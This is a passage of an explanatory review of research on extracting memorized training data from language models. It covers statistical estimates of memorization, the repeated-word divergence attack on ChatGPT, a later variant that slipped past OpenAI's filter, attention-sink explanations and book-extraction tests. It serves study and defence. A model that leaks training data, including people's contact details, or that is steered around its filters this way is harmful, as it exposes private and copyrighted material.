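If biologists mark 100 fish and later find 10 marked ones in a catch of 50, they estimate the population at 100 × 50 ÷ 10, or 500 fish.

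Mark-and-recapture assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. Suppose a lake holds 100 bold fish, each with a 50 per cent chance of being caught each time, and 900 shy fish, each with a 1 per cent chance. Each catch will contain about 59 fish, of which 50 are bold and 9 are shy. About 25 fish will be in both catches, nearly all of them bold. The estimate is then 59 × 59 ÷ 25, or about 139 fish instead of 1,000, because it misses most of the shy ones. Memorized strings differ in the same way, since a model is far more likely to output a common licence than a paragraph from an obscure web page. Nasr and colleagues found that mark-and-recapture greatly underestimated the total for this reason.

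They turned to a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. It doesn't require all items to be equally likely. If a researcher has made n draws and n₁ items have turned up exactly once, then

chance that the next draw is new ≈ n₁ ÷ n

Of the n draws, n₁ produced an item that appears nowhere else in the sample. The last draw was new only if it was one of these, so if each draw was equally likely to have come last, the chance that the last one was new is n₁ ÷ n. The next draw should have about the same chance of being new.

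For example, a model has written 20 memorized strings. A licence came up eight times, a product description four times, a line of poetry twice, and six other strings once each. The researcher has seen nine different strings, and the chance that the next one is new is about 6 ÷ 20, or 30 per cent. If it is new, the estimate for the following draw becomes 7 ÷ 21, or 33 per cent. If it repeats one of the six, only five strings have appeared once, and the estimate falls to 5 ÷ 21, or 24 per cent.

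To forecast further ahead, Nasr and colleagues simulated this process. Their program uses the Good-Turing probabilities to draw an imaginary next string, which may be new or a repeat, adds it to the counts, and recalculates the probabilities. After many repetitions, the number of different strings is the forecast. The last column of the table of models shows the results.

These forecasts are much too low. The method predicted about 3.6 million strings for GPT-Neo 6B from a billion tokens. The team then generated 500 times as much text and found more than 30 million. Three other estimators from ecology did worse, predicting between 2.3 and 2.5 million.

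The formula can correctly estimate the chance that the next string is new and still give a wrong long-range forecast. Suppose that chance is 30 per cent. There might be 100 unseen strings with a probability of 0.3 per cent each, or a million with a probability of 0.00003 per cent each. A small sample would look nearly the same in both cases. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which uses a related estimator to estimate how many theorems a model knows, treats items seen once or twice as evidence of a larger number of unseen items. But a sample must be large before the rarest strings appear in it even once or twice. For GPT-Neo 6B, the forecast became accurate only after the model had produced about 500 million memorized strings, counting repeats, and a billion tokens of output contain only a few million. The extrapolated totals in the table are therefore minimums, and for the same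 reason Nasr and colleagues put little trust in the method's figure for ChatGPT.

Nasr and colleagues extracted nearly a gigabyte of text from GPT-Neo 6B. The 2022 study implied eight gigabytes, but that figure counts every copy of a repeated passage. Since the model can be compressed to a few gigabytes without becoming less useful, Nasr and colleagues suggest that verbatim training text takes up about 10 per cent of its capacity. This estimate is probably too high, because ordinary text compresses well and a model that already predicts English needs less space than the raw text would take.

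### How much of the discoverable text can an outsider extract?

Nasr and colleagues also used GPT-Neo 6B to compare the two definitions of memorization. The 2022 study had already tested thousands of passages from The Pile for discoverability. Nasr's team checked which of those passages appeared in the several hundred billion tokens that the model generated from random prompts.

| | Discoverable | Not discoverable | Total |
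|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted with random prompts | 1,799 | 618 | 2,417 |
| Not extracted | 3,211 | 11,019 | 14,230 |
| Total | 5,010 | 11,637 | 16,647 |

Of the 5,010 discoverable passages, random prompts recovered 1,799, or 36 per cent (the paper gives 35). They recovered only 5 per cent of the passages that were not discoverable. A test with true prefixes is therefore a useful guide to what an outsider can extract, and it takes much less computation than generating hundreds of billions of tokens. The table doesn't show what share of The Pile the model has memorized, because the sample favours repeated passages.

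Of the 5,628 passages the model is known to have memorized, 618 (11 per cent) were extractable but not discoverable, so discoverable text isn't a strict upper limit on what can be extracted. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the 2022 test missed these passages because it used greedy decoding, whereas sampling can also produce text other than the model's top prediction at each step.

Both methods probably missed some memorized passages. If we treat the two tests as the two catches in a mark-and-recapture study, the formula gives 5,010 × 2,417 ÷ 1,799, or about 6,700 memorized passages, roughly 1,100 more than the tests found together. The true number is likely to be higher, because passages with many copies in The Pile are easier to find by either method, which increases the overlap between the tests and lowers the estimate.

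These results largely explain why earlier attacks had recovered so little. Random prompts recovered more than a third of the discoverable passages, but they should have recovered almost none if the main obstacle for outsiders had been not knowing the true prefixes. On this sample, the choice of prompt therefore accounts for a factor of about three, whereas the earlier results differed by a factor of about 100,000. The main obstacle had been verification, and once a program could search hundreds of billions of tokens, it also became worthwhile to generate that many. The choice of prompt may matter more for text that occurs only once.

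More sampling would recover some of the remaining 3,211 passages, but some memorized text is too improbable for sampling to reach. Cooper and colleagues showed this with *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B. For each point in the book, they calculated the exact probability that the model, given the previous 50 tokens, would produce the correct next 50. For comparison, they did the same with a book by the same author published after the model's training data ended. A higher probability than any passage in the later book is evidence of memorization, and passages that met this standard covered 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*. Yet only 12.3 per cent of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7 per cent if up to five tokens could differ.

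The least probable memorized passage had a probability of about 10⁻²¹. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a narrower definition of extractable memorization, under which a passage counts only if it passes the matched comparison and a fixed procedure is almost certain to reproduce it within a realistic number of attempts.

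## The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT

Most of the models in the last section continue the text they are given. ChatGPT answers messages instead, and the five-token prompts that had extracted training text from every other model extracted almost none from it. Nasr and colleagues studied the version that OpenAI offered to developers as gpt-3.5-turbo, to which they had only black-box access.

### Why the earlier attack failed

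One obstacle was the chat format. A chat service places the user's message in a template with markers that show who is speaking, and the model starts writing only after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. If a user sends half a sentence, the model receives it as a finished message and will most likely answer it rather than complete it. The service adds the markers automatically, and the user can't remove them.

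Alignment was the other obstacle, because an aligned model may decline to continue a passage even when asked. Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the opening of a text about the BBC, cut off just before the number of staff, and asked it to copy the opening and continue. ChatGPT apologized and replied that the user hadn't given complete information about the number of staff. The team later showed that ChatGPT had memorized the passage.

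To measure the effect of these obstacles, they asked ChatGPT to copy random five-token snippets and then continue. In one published example it copied the snippet correctly, greeted the user and offered to help. Across 50 million tokens of output, only 0.02 per cent belonged to 50-token strings that also occur in the auxiliary dataset. The figure for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the related OpenAI model that isn't tuned for conversation, was 0.85 per cent. Even OPT 1.3B, which had the lowest rate of the other models, reached 0.031 per cent. (The paper says that ChatGPT appeared 50 times more private than any earlier model. That is roughly right for the instruct model but not for OPT.)

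Either ChatGPT had memorized very little, or it had memorized a lot and rarely output it. Small models memorize less, so the result could have meant that ChatGPT was very small, but the team thought it was too capable for a model that size. The instruct model's much higher rate suggested that ChatGPT had memorized the text and that chat training made it less likely to output it. This comparison is imperfect because OpenAI hasn't published how the two models are related.

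Llama 2 allows a cleaner comparison because Meta released both the base model and the chat model built from it. For the 2025 version of their study, Nasr and colleagues gave several models the same kind of five-token prompt, 1,000 times each.

| Model | Tuned for conversation? | Share of output memorized |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | No | 4.11% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Yes | 0.0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | No | 2.48% |
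| gpt-3.5-turbo | Yes | 0.08% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 0.60% |

None of the three Llama 2 chat models produced detectable training text. These figures are rough because each model generated only 1,000 completions, and the instruct model's rate is about three times its rate in the larger test. GPT-4's rate suggests that chat training suppresses memorized text better in some models than in others.

### Asking for a single word

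The attack that got past both obstacles begins with a harmless request to repeat one word indefinitely. ChatGPT does so several hundred times, then switches to unrelated text. The team calls this change divergence, and *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* reports that it happened almost every time. Most of the text after divergence is nonsense, but a small part is copied from the training data. OpenAI has since blocked this form of the attack.

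The attacker gives ChatGPT a prompt that contains only one word, repeated many times, and doesn't ask for private or copyrighted text. If ChatGPT outputs a varied 50-token passage, it can't be copying that passage from the prompt.

In one transcript from the 2023 paper, the team asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "book", and after many repetitions it began to write what reads like a book-review blog. One sentence lists the works of the children's author Holly Black and matches existing text for far longer than coincidence could explain. Much of the text around it appears to be invented. In a summary of another novel, for example, the heroine is "torn between Fowler and a soldier named Fowler". Memorized and newly composed sentences alternate, and a reader can't reliably tell them apart by style.

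For 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, a journalist also checked some of the published outputs by hand and traced passages to pages on the open web, including CNN articles, Goodreads reviews, fan wikis and a casino wholesaler's website.

### What the attack recovered

Nasr and colleagues spent $200 in usage fees to extract more than 10,000 different memorized examples, or several megabytes of text, at about two cents per example. In the 2025 version of the study, the count is 27,171 for the same $200, although the figure in the introduction is still "more than 10,000."

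Under this attack, ChatGPT produced memorized text about 150 times as often as in the test with five-token snippets. About 3 per cent of its output was memorized, more than three times the instruct model's rate. In the team's strongest configuration, the share was over 5 per cent. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* mistakenly describes the 3 per cent as a share of ChatGPT's training data. The experiment measured only how much of the output was copied, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how large the training set is.

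Thousands of the extracted strings were short, but several hundred were longer than 1,000 characters. The longest, from a website's terms of service, had more than 4,000. Some examples overlap. Four of the 100 longest contain the same text about the silent film star Harry Carey, so 10,000 examples don't correspond to 10,000 separate documents.

The extracted text included paragraphs from novels, complete poems such as "The Raven", the full abstract of a paper in *Nature*, and bibliographic details of hundreds of other papers. It also included a great deal of code, most often JavaScript that had probably entered the training data from web pages that weren't cleaned properly. Other outputs contained sexual material, text about guns and war, or the contact details of real people.

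Random identifiers are especially strong evidence of memorization because no model could produce them from the general patterns of language. ChatGPT produced an exact bitcoin address and several working web addresses that contained long random strings. Some of the boilerplate, such as alphabetical lists of countries and sequences of dates, is weaker evidence. The requirement that a match be hard to predict should have excluded the simplest of these, but some may have remained.

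Some of ChatGPT's outputs joined two memorized texts. One combined wording from two common software licences, the GPL and the MIT licence. Each part can be an exact copy even if no document contains the whole, so a match for one sentence doesn't show that the next came from the same source.

### Why the choice of word mattered

The yield depended heavily on the repeated word. The team tried common words, single letters and symbols, and "company" produced 164 times as many memorized examples as "know". Yields differed because some words made ChatGPT diverge less often, and some led to less training text even when it did diverge.

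All the successful words were single tokens. When the team used a word that ChatGPT reads as two or more tokens, the model either kept repeating it correctly or replied that doing so would not be productive. It never switched from repeating the word to producing other text. This pattern was clear in the 2023 experiments, but Breitenbach and Wood (2024), in *Bye Bye Bye*, later obtained training text from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with repeated sequences of more than one token.

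The repeated word also had some influence on the subject of the output. "Book" and "poem" tended to produce literature, and sexual words tended to produce sexual material. But the attacker could not request a particular document or a particular person's details. Nasr and colleagues thought that stronger, undiscovered prompts might make such targeted extraction possible.

### How much more could ChatGPT reveal?

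ChatGPT rarely produced the same memorized string twice. Over 93 per cent of the distinct strings appeared once, 4 per cent appeared twice, and only 0.05 per cent appeared ten times or more. For every 100 distinct strings, 93 appeared once and the other seven appeared roughly 17 to 35 times in total. By the Good-Turing rule, the chance that the next memorized string would be new was therefore between 73 and 85 per cent, so the team clearly stopped long before the attack ran out of new strings.

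It is much harder to say how large the supply was. Nasr and colleagues made two estimates.

| Method | Estimated total | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Good-Turing simulation | At least 1.5 million different 50-token strings | Far too little data for a long-range forecast |
| Comparison with GPT-Neo 6B | Hundreds of millions of strings, about a gigabyte of text | Assumes that two very different models follow similar curves |

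The first estimate is almost certainly too low, because the ChatGPT sample was more than a thousand times smaller than the one the method needed for GPT-Neo 6B. It is useful only as a minimum, and it counts only text that occurs in the auxiliary dataset.

For the second estimate, the team plotted the number of different memorized strings against the total number, repeats included. This curve flattens when a model starts to run out of new strings. ChatGPT's curve rose more steeply than that of any model with public weights, and it had hardly begun to flatten. The team then estimated how much text ChatGPT would reveal if its curve went on to flatten roughly as GPT-Neo 6B's had.

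The estimate's two figures, 200 million 50-token strings and one gigabyte of text, are consistent if the strings overlap so heavily that each adds only one new token. At about five characters per token, 200 million new tokens come to roughly a gigabyte. Without any overlap, the strings would total about 50 gigabytes.

A gigabyte is only a reasonable guess at the order of magnitude. It is several hundred times the amount of text the team extracted, and the ChatGPT data don't show where the curve would start to flatten. GPT-Neo 6B is also a base model with a different training set. The team expected the true total to be higher. Their more modest claim, that a larger budget could recover more than ten times as much text as they had found, is better supported because it requires a much shorter extrapolation. Extracting a whole gigabyte would have cost tens of thousands of dollars even if the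 yield had never fallen.

### Testing for text already known to be there

The repeated-word attack showed that ChatGPT had memorized a lot of its training data, but it was too specific to ChatGPT to be used as a test for other models. The usual test, for discoverable memorization, requires true prefixes from the training data. Outsiders normally had none for ChatGPT because OpenAI keeps the training set secret, but the attack supplied some by revealing part of that set.

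Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest examples they had extracted, gave ChatGPT each one without its last 50 tokens, and checked whether it produced those tokens. They then repeated the test on the instruct model.

| Model | Exact completions | Exact or nearly exact completions |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo (chat) | 3.5% | About 7.5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 75% | 84% |

A completion counted as nearly exact if it differed from the true text by at most about five tokens. The chat model failed more than nine times out of ten even by this looser standard, although every passage in the test had come from that model.

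The instruct model completed three-quarters of these passages exactly, although it had not produced any of them in the attack. Both models must therefore have learned the text from the same or very similar training data, probably before OpenAI tuned them for different purposes. The tuning did not erase it. Nasr and colleagues suggest that this is because tuning is much shorter than the original training, and models usually take a long time to forget what they have memorized.

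The percentages don't apply to memorized text in general, because the sample contained only text that the attack had already extracted, and the longest examples came with long prefixes, which make a passage easier to complete. But both models received the same passages, so the choice of passages can't easily explain why one model completed about 20 times as many as the other.

The test also does not separate the effects of the chat format from those of alignment. ChatGPT may have treated some prefixes as messages to answer and declined to continue others. The paper names alignment only as the likely cause of the low rate. A later experiment confirms that the text could still be extracted. After fine-tuning on other examples to make it continue text again, the chat model exactly completed over 75 per cent of a similar set of passages.

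### What this means for audits

Suppose an auditor tests 100,000 training passages, of which a model has memorized 1,000. At the rates from this experiment, the chat model would complete 35 of the memorized passages, and the auditor would report that it had memorized 0.035 per cent of the sample. The instruct model would complete 750, or 0.75 per cent of the sample, which is much closer to the true figure of 1 per cent. Even a careful auditor with the entire training set could underestimate memorization by a factor of nearly 30 because the only access was through the chat model.

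The test with random snippets was misleading in the same way. It made ChatGPT look like the most private model in the study, but after the repeated-word attack, Nasr and colleagues called it the least private they had examined. Neither standard test would have revealed the problem to OpenAI. The team doesn't know what privacy tests OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-3.5-turbo, but suspects OpenAI ran some, because its published reports on other products include privacy analyses.

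OpenAI had announced that 100 million people used ChatGPT every week, but as far as the team could tell, none of them had noticed that it could output training data so often, either.

The 3.5 per cent figure is an estimate of how often a user who typed the beginning of one of these passages would receive the rest, so it is relevant to accidental copying in everyday use. Chat training had helped a great deal by that measure. But the figure is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can extract, because the attacker can look for a prompt that works better than the true prefix.

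Testing the base model comes closer to measuring what the weights contain, and the team concludes that auditing ChatGPT's base model might have been fairly easy. But OpenAI had not released that model, and the outside researchers could run their comparison only because OpenAI happened to sell access to the instruct model as well. A base-model test also can't measure how much memorized text the finished product will output, since developers add alignment and filters to block some of it. The team therefore recommends testing the base model, the aligned model and the complete product.

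Later evidence supports the general point. Cooper notes that models aligned to act as chatbots tend not to emit training data under standard extraction procedures. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that the base version of Llama 3.1 405B readily reproduces text from books, while the instruction-tuned version reproduces hardly more than would be expected without memorization. Cooper criticized this paper for counting matches as short as five words, so the Llama 2 comparison, which required matches of at least 50 tokens, is better evidence.

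### Discovery and disclosure

On 11 July 2023, while working on attacks for another paper, Milad Nasr noticed that ChatGPT responded strangely to prompts that contained repeated words. Neither he nor his colleagues understood why. On 31 July they compared the outputs with The Pile for the first time and found long passages in common.

In early August several independent researchers noticed the same glitch, but they didn't realize that the strange text was training data. Breitenbach and Wood, who work on security at Dropbox, report that the company had found a related problem in April. Repeated characters in a prompt could make OpenAI's models ignore their instructions and write irrelevant text, which the Dropbox researchers took for hallucination, or made-up content. Nasr's team could identify the text as copied because they had an index of public training data to search.

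The researchers sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August and published it 90 days later, on 28 November. In computer security, companies commonly get 90 days to fix a flaw before it is made public. The researchers also informed the developers of the other models in the study. By the time the paper appeared, OpenAI was filtering prompts of this kind, and ChatGPT refused the request when 404 Media tried it.

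### Other models diverged but revealed little

Nasr and colleagues originally wrote that the attack was specific to gpt-3.5-turbo and had not worked on any other production model they had tried. In the 2025 version of the study, they specify that it failed on GPT-4 and report wider tests showing that divergence itself is common.

All 12 open models tested diverged when asked to repeat a word. The divergence rate was 32 per cent for OPT 1.3B and 85 per cent for Pythia 1.4B, so it doesn't depend on size alone. But the text they produced after diverging was almost never training data. Pythia 1.4B and 6.9B diverged into memorized text in less than 0.05 per cent of cases, and LLaMA 65B did so in less than 0.14 per cent.

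Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44 per cent of 3,750 attempts, and 0.35 per cent of the tokens in the divergent outputs were memorized. The memorized tokens came from 23 documents and cost the team $113 to extract, or about $5 per document. Google has since adopted the attack to test its models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on a later model family, gives a divergence rate of about 59 per cent, with roughly 0.2 per cent of the divergent text memorized.

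What ChatGPT wrote after diverging was therefore more unusual than the divergence itself. The open models had memorized enough to leak. Pythia 1.4B, for example, had produced more than 800,000 different memorized strings when the team prompted it with snippets of Wikipedia. A repeated word seems to work less well than a few words from a web page on a base model, which continues ordinary text anyway. It worked far better on ChatGPT, because ordinary prompts led ChatGPT to answer like an assistant.

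## Why repeating one word changes what a model writes

In the repeated-word attack, ChatGPT stops repeating the word, and some of what it writes next is training text. Researchers can now explain fairly well why several open models stop repeating the word, but explanations for why training text follows are still mostly conjecture.

### A sudden stop after about 250 repeats

Nasr and colleagues measured how likely a model is to repeat a word it has already written many times. They tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct because OpenAI supplied token probabilities for it but not for the chat model they had attacked. After about 250 repeats of a single-token word, the chance of another repeat fell rapidly from 90 per cent to below 0.1 per cent. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99 per cent even after several thousand repeats.

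The chance that the model will stop repeating the word changes as the repeats accumulate. In this test, it changed only when the repeats were identical single tokens. Nasr and colleagues had no explanation for that restriction.

### The end-of-document hypothesis

They did suggest that the model abandons its task because of how developers prepare training text. Documents vary in length, but training examples usually have a fixed length. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard solution, called packing. Developers join all the documents into one long string, with a special marker token between them, and cut it into equal pieces. One piece might contain the end of a recipe, a whole news story and the start of a legal notice. Text before a marker rarely helps to predict the text after it, so the model learns to ignore the earlier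 text when it reaches a marker.

If users could insert the end-of-document marker into a prompt, the model might ignore its instructions and begin a new document. OpenAI blocks this. Nasr and colleagues suspected that a long run of one token has an effect similar to the marker's.

Their evidence comes from the attention mechanism of LLaMA 7B. A model of this kind, called a transformer, represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and revises that state layer by layer. Attention is the step that brings in information from earlier tokens. The model computes a query from the current token's state, and a key and a value from the state of every token up to and including the current one. It scores how well the query matches each key, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

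weight on token j = exp(score of j) ÷ Σ exp(score of i)

output = Σ (weight on j × value of j)

The output is a weighted average of the values, which the model adds to the current token's state. Each layer runs many such calculations in parallel, in units called attention heads.

Nasr and colleagues gave LLaMA 7B a single token repeated many times and examined the attention queries in its last layer. As the number of repeats grew, these queries quickly came to resemble the query of LLaMA's beginning-of-sequence token, which marks the start of a text, while queries from ordinary generated text did not. The researchers concluded that LLaMA's predictions after many repeats may resemble its predictions at the start of a new text.

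This evidence is indirect because a query captures only part of the hidden state, so two tokens with similar queries could still lead to different predictions. The 2025 version of the study leaves the cause of divergence to future work.

### Attention sinks

Later research links the resemblance to how transformers treat the first token. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Most models learn to put it on the first token, which every later token can attend to. A token used this way is called an attention sink. The first token's value vector is usually small, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the current token's state.

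Barbero and colleagues give an example from Google's Gemma 7B. One head in the first layer responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, which amounts to doing nothing. In a typical prompt, sinks absorbed almost 80 per cent of Llama 3.1 405B's attention. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports the explanation that sinks form because attention weights must add up to 1. It found no sinks in models of up to a billion parameters trained with a form of attention that lacks this constraint.

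Models can depend heavily on attention sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how Xiao and colleagues discovered this while trying to save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens. When the first few tokens dropped out, the model's perplexity rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping four of them brought it back down.

### How repeated tokens pass for the first token

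To use the first token as a sink, a model must tell it apart from the others. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains how Llama 2 7B does this and why repetition interferes with it.

The process begins in the first attention layer, whose heads tend to attend to any token other than the current one. The first token has no earlier tokens, so it can attend only to itself. This makes its hidden state distinctive enough for a single neuron to separate first tokens from all others.

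Two neurons in the second layer then respond to the mark by adding very large values to the first token's state. The state's norm, or overall size, becomes far greater than an ordinary token's, and heads in later layers attend to the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the extreme values in Llama 2 7B to the same layer. They found that the layer's output grows with the square of the input's component along one direction. This component is small for most tokens but large enough in a marked token to produce an enormous output.

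A long run of identical tokens ends up with the same mark. Llama 2 uses position only when computing queries and keys, so in the first layer every copy of a word has exactly the same value, v. Suppose n copies follow a prefix of k other tokens. The last copy's attention output is an average of the prefix values and many copies of v. If all the weights were equal, a prefix of 4 tokens followed by 996 copies would contribute only 0.4 per cent of the average. In general, no single weight can exceed c ÷ n for some constant c, which gives

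distance between the output and v ≤ 2 × r × k × c ÷ n

where r is the size of the largest value vector. Doubling the number of repeats halves this limit. A word that stands alone can attend only to itself, so its output is exactly v. With enough repeats, the last copy therefore becomes indistinguishable from a word with nothing before it. Yona and colleagues prove that this holds for the whole network as well as for one layer, because each later layer can magnify the difference by no more than a fixed factor. They also measured the effect in Llama 2. After a short prefix and 500 repeats, the first attention layer's output was already close to its output for the word alone.

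The proof suggests that the model stops repeating the word because, after enough copies of "poem", it predicts what would follow a single "poem" at the start of a text, which is rarely another "poem". Unlike a complete reset, this would also explain why the repeated word influenced the subject of ChatGPT's output. With a two-token word, the average would mix two different values and match neither, so the model might never reach the same state. That fits the 2023 measurements, although Breitenbach and Wood's later success with longer sequences shows that identical single tokens aren't always necessary.

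### What the ablations show

The team tested the neurons' role by ablation, which means switching off part of a model to see what changes. They picked the neurons that added most to the first token's state and set their output to zero. The norms of the first token and the repeated tokens fell sharply, so the same neurons cause the extreme values in both cases.

They found such neurons in four models, in the second or third layer.

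| Model | Repeats needed to produce a sink | Neurons identified |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 7B | 450 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | 2 |

The details vary between models. The way the first layer marked tokens was specific to Llama 2, and even in that model some words never produced a sink, no matter how many times the researchers repeated them.

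The ablation explains the extreme norms but doesn't by itself show that they make a model change the subject. The best evidence for that is a repair that Yona and colleagues propose. While the model processes a prompt, the repair takes one sink neuron's activity at the second token, where it is normally low, and copies it to every later position. The first token keeps its sink, but no other token can acquire one. This reduced the problem in the paper's examples, but Yona and colleagues don't report how often it succeeds.

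The repair changed scores on five standard tests only slightly, and the paper calls the changes negligible. Llama 2's scores moved by less than one percentage point in either direction. Mistral's fell on all five tests, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. The largest loss was 1.8 points, for LLaMA 1 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are truthful. Only someone who controls the weights can make the repair. It doesn't stop the states of repeated tokens from converging, an effect that follows from the design of the transformer.

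A filter that looks for repeated words would be easier to add but would miss related inputs. The team found that Llama 2's first layer uses different heads for different groups of tokens, and that a sequence of distinct tokens from one group could also produce extreme norms. The paper doesn't measure how often these sequences make a model diverge or reveal training text.

Researchers still disagree about how the extreme values relate to sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that sinks result from the sudden amplification of the first token, because sinks appear only in later layers. Sun and colleagues found that rearranging the normalization steps, which keep hidden states at a standard scale, can remove the extreme values without removing the sinks, so Yona's mechanism isn't the only way for a model to form a sink.

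### From Llama to ChatGPT

No outsider has examined the weights of gpt-3.5-turbo, so applying this explanation to ChatGPT is conjecture. The convergence proof applies only if position affects only queries and keys, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the model's design meets that condition. GPT-2's design doesn't, because it adds a different vector to the token embedding at each position, so two copies of a word start out with different values.

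GPT-2 also forms its sink differently. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied the smallest version, with 124 million weights. When they replaced the first position's vector with the second's, later tokens' attention to the first token fell to 3 per cent of its usual level. Erasing the first token's identity but keeping its position left the sink almost unchanged. They conclude that no one mechanism produces all sinks. In a model like GPT-2, a repeated word at position 300 would not obviously be treated as the first token. If ChatGPT forms its sink the same way, its divergence would need another explanation.

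### Why training text follows

Even a complete explanation of divergence would not explain why ChatGPT then produces training text, which Yona and colleagues acknowledge is still unclear. They say that other models also output training data after repeated tokens, but their example from Pythia 12B only paraphrases a web page about 3D printing, so it would not count as extraction under the 50-token rule.

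Divergence may take ChatGPT out of the conversational setting OpenAI tuned it for and make it write like a base model. Base models occasionally copy training text regardless of the prompt. This could explain some of the leakage but probably not all of it, because ChatGPT produced memorized text more than three times as often under the attack as the instruct model did with ordinary snippets.

Divergence alone is not enough to make a model leak training data. Nasr and colleagues report that LLaMA 7B diverges after many repeats but doesn't emit training data, though the test with Wikipedia snippets showed that it had memorized plenty.

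The team also speculated that ChatGPT had memorized an unusually large amount of text because OpenAI trained it on the same text many times. They reasoned that a company serving millions of users would favour a small model trained for longer. Llama 2 7B, for example, trained on two trillion tokens, outperforms a 13B model trained on one trillion. Longer training usually means repeated passes, or epochs, over the same data.

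In support, Nasr and colleagues cite their C4 experiment, in which models trained on the same text more times memorized more of it. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many times it reused its data, and the number can't be inferred from this experiment. The team also prompted the C4 models only with snippets of web text, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained for more epochs is more likely to leak data when it diverges.

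Results from the RedPajama 7B model suggest that heavy memorization isn't enough either. When prompted with ordinary snippets, it leaked training text more often than the instruct model, but when prompted with repeated words, it and the other open models tested almost never diverged into training text. ChatGPT may have memorized far more than RedPajama, or chat training may have changed what ChatGPT does after diverging, but nobody has distinguished between these explanations.

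Some words made ChatGPT diverge less often than others, perhaps because they were poor at producing sinks, as some words are in Llama 2. But neither this nor extra epochs would explain why some words led to less training text even after ChatGPT had diverged.

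## Extraction from production chatbots after the repeated-word fix

By November 2023, OpenAI had responded to the repeated-word attack by rejecting any prompt that repeated a single token too many times. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that ChatGPT had also begun to flag requests to repeat certain words forever as violations of its terms of service. These measures blocked the published attack but did not remove the memorized text from the model.

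### Patching an exploit

Nasr's team explained the problem with two terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could attack, and an exploit is a particular attack on it. For example, a website has a vulnerability if it inserts whatever visitors type into the commands it sends to its database. A visitor who types a command to delete a table uses an exploit. The owner can block any input that contains that command, but the site will still run other harmful ones.

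Filtering prompts that ask ChatGPT to repeat a word can block that exploit, but it doesn't fix the underlying vulnerabilities, which are that language models memorize training data and can diverge from their usual chat behavior. In the 2025 version of their study, Nasr and colleagues wrote that this attack no longer worked but that the general problem of divergence remained. They expected their other attack, which uses OpenAI's fine-tuning service, to be harder to block.

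In January 2024 Breitenbach and Wood found that the filter caught repeated single tokens, which the 2023 paper had emphasized, but missed some longer repeated sequences. They told OpenAI on 24 January, and by 29 January the filter covered longer sequences too.

The text Breitenbach and Wood recovered is weaker evidence of extraction than the 2023 results. GPT-3.5 wrote several sentences from a software tool's manual. They counted more than 100 matching tokens in total, but the longest match in any one sentence was 43 tokens, short of the usual minimum of 50. GPT-4 wrote a passage from the Book of Genesis that was close, but not identical, to a published translation. The experiment shows that the filter had a gap, but not how much training text an attacker could have obtained through it.

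### Newer models still diverge

Google's repeated-token tests cover three generations of Gemini models. Each test consists of 3,750 prompts, 30 for each of 125 single-token characters.

| Model | Attempts that diverged | Divergent text that was memorized |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite | About 69% | About 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 family | About 59% | About 0.2% |

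The first row comes from Nasr and colleagues and the other two from *Gemini 2.5*. The newer models diverged more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so Google had not removed this vulnerability. When they did not diverge, they had often refused to repeat the token or misunderstood the request.

The share of training data in the divergent text was low, roughly a tenth of that in ChatGPT's output under the 2023 attack. The memorized text from the newer Gemini models was often boilerplate code or web content. Google can compare outputs with its actual training data, so the low figures can't be due to gaps in a substitute such as the auxiliary dataset.

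Repeated tokens are therefore a poor way to extract text from Gemini, but Gemini may still have memorized a lot. A later experiment recovered most of a novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro by a different method.

### Asking a chatbot for a whole book

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether someone with only black-box access could extract a particular book. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried this on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3.

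They chose thirteen books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized heavily. Eleven are under copyright in the United States, and the other two, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, are in the public domain. None of the four companies has disclosed exactly what it trained on, but all thirteen appear in Books3, a collection that had circulated online since 2020, so the companies could easily have trained on them.

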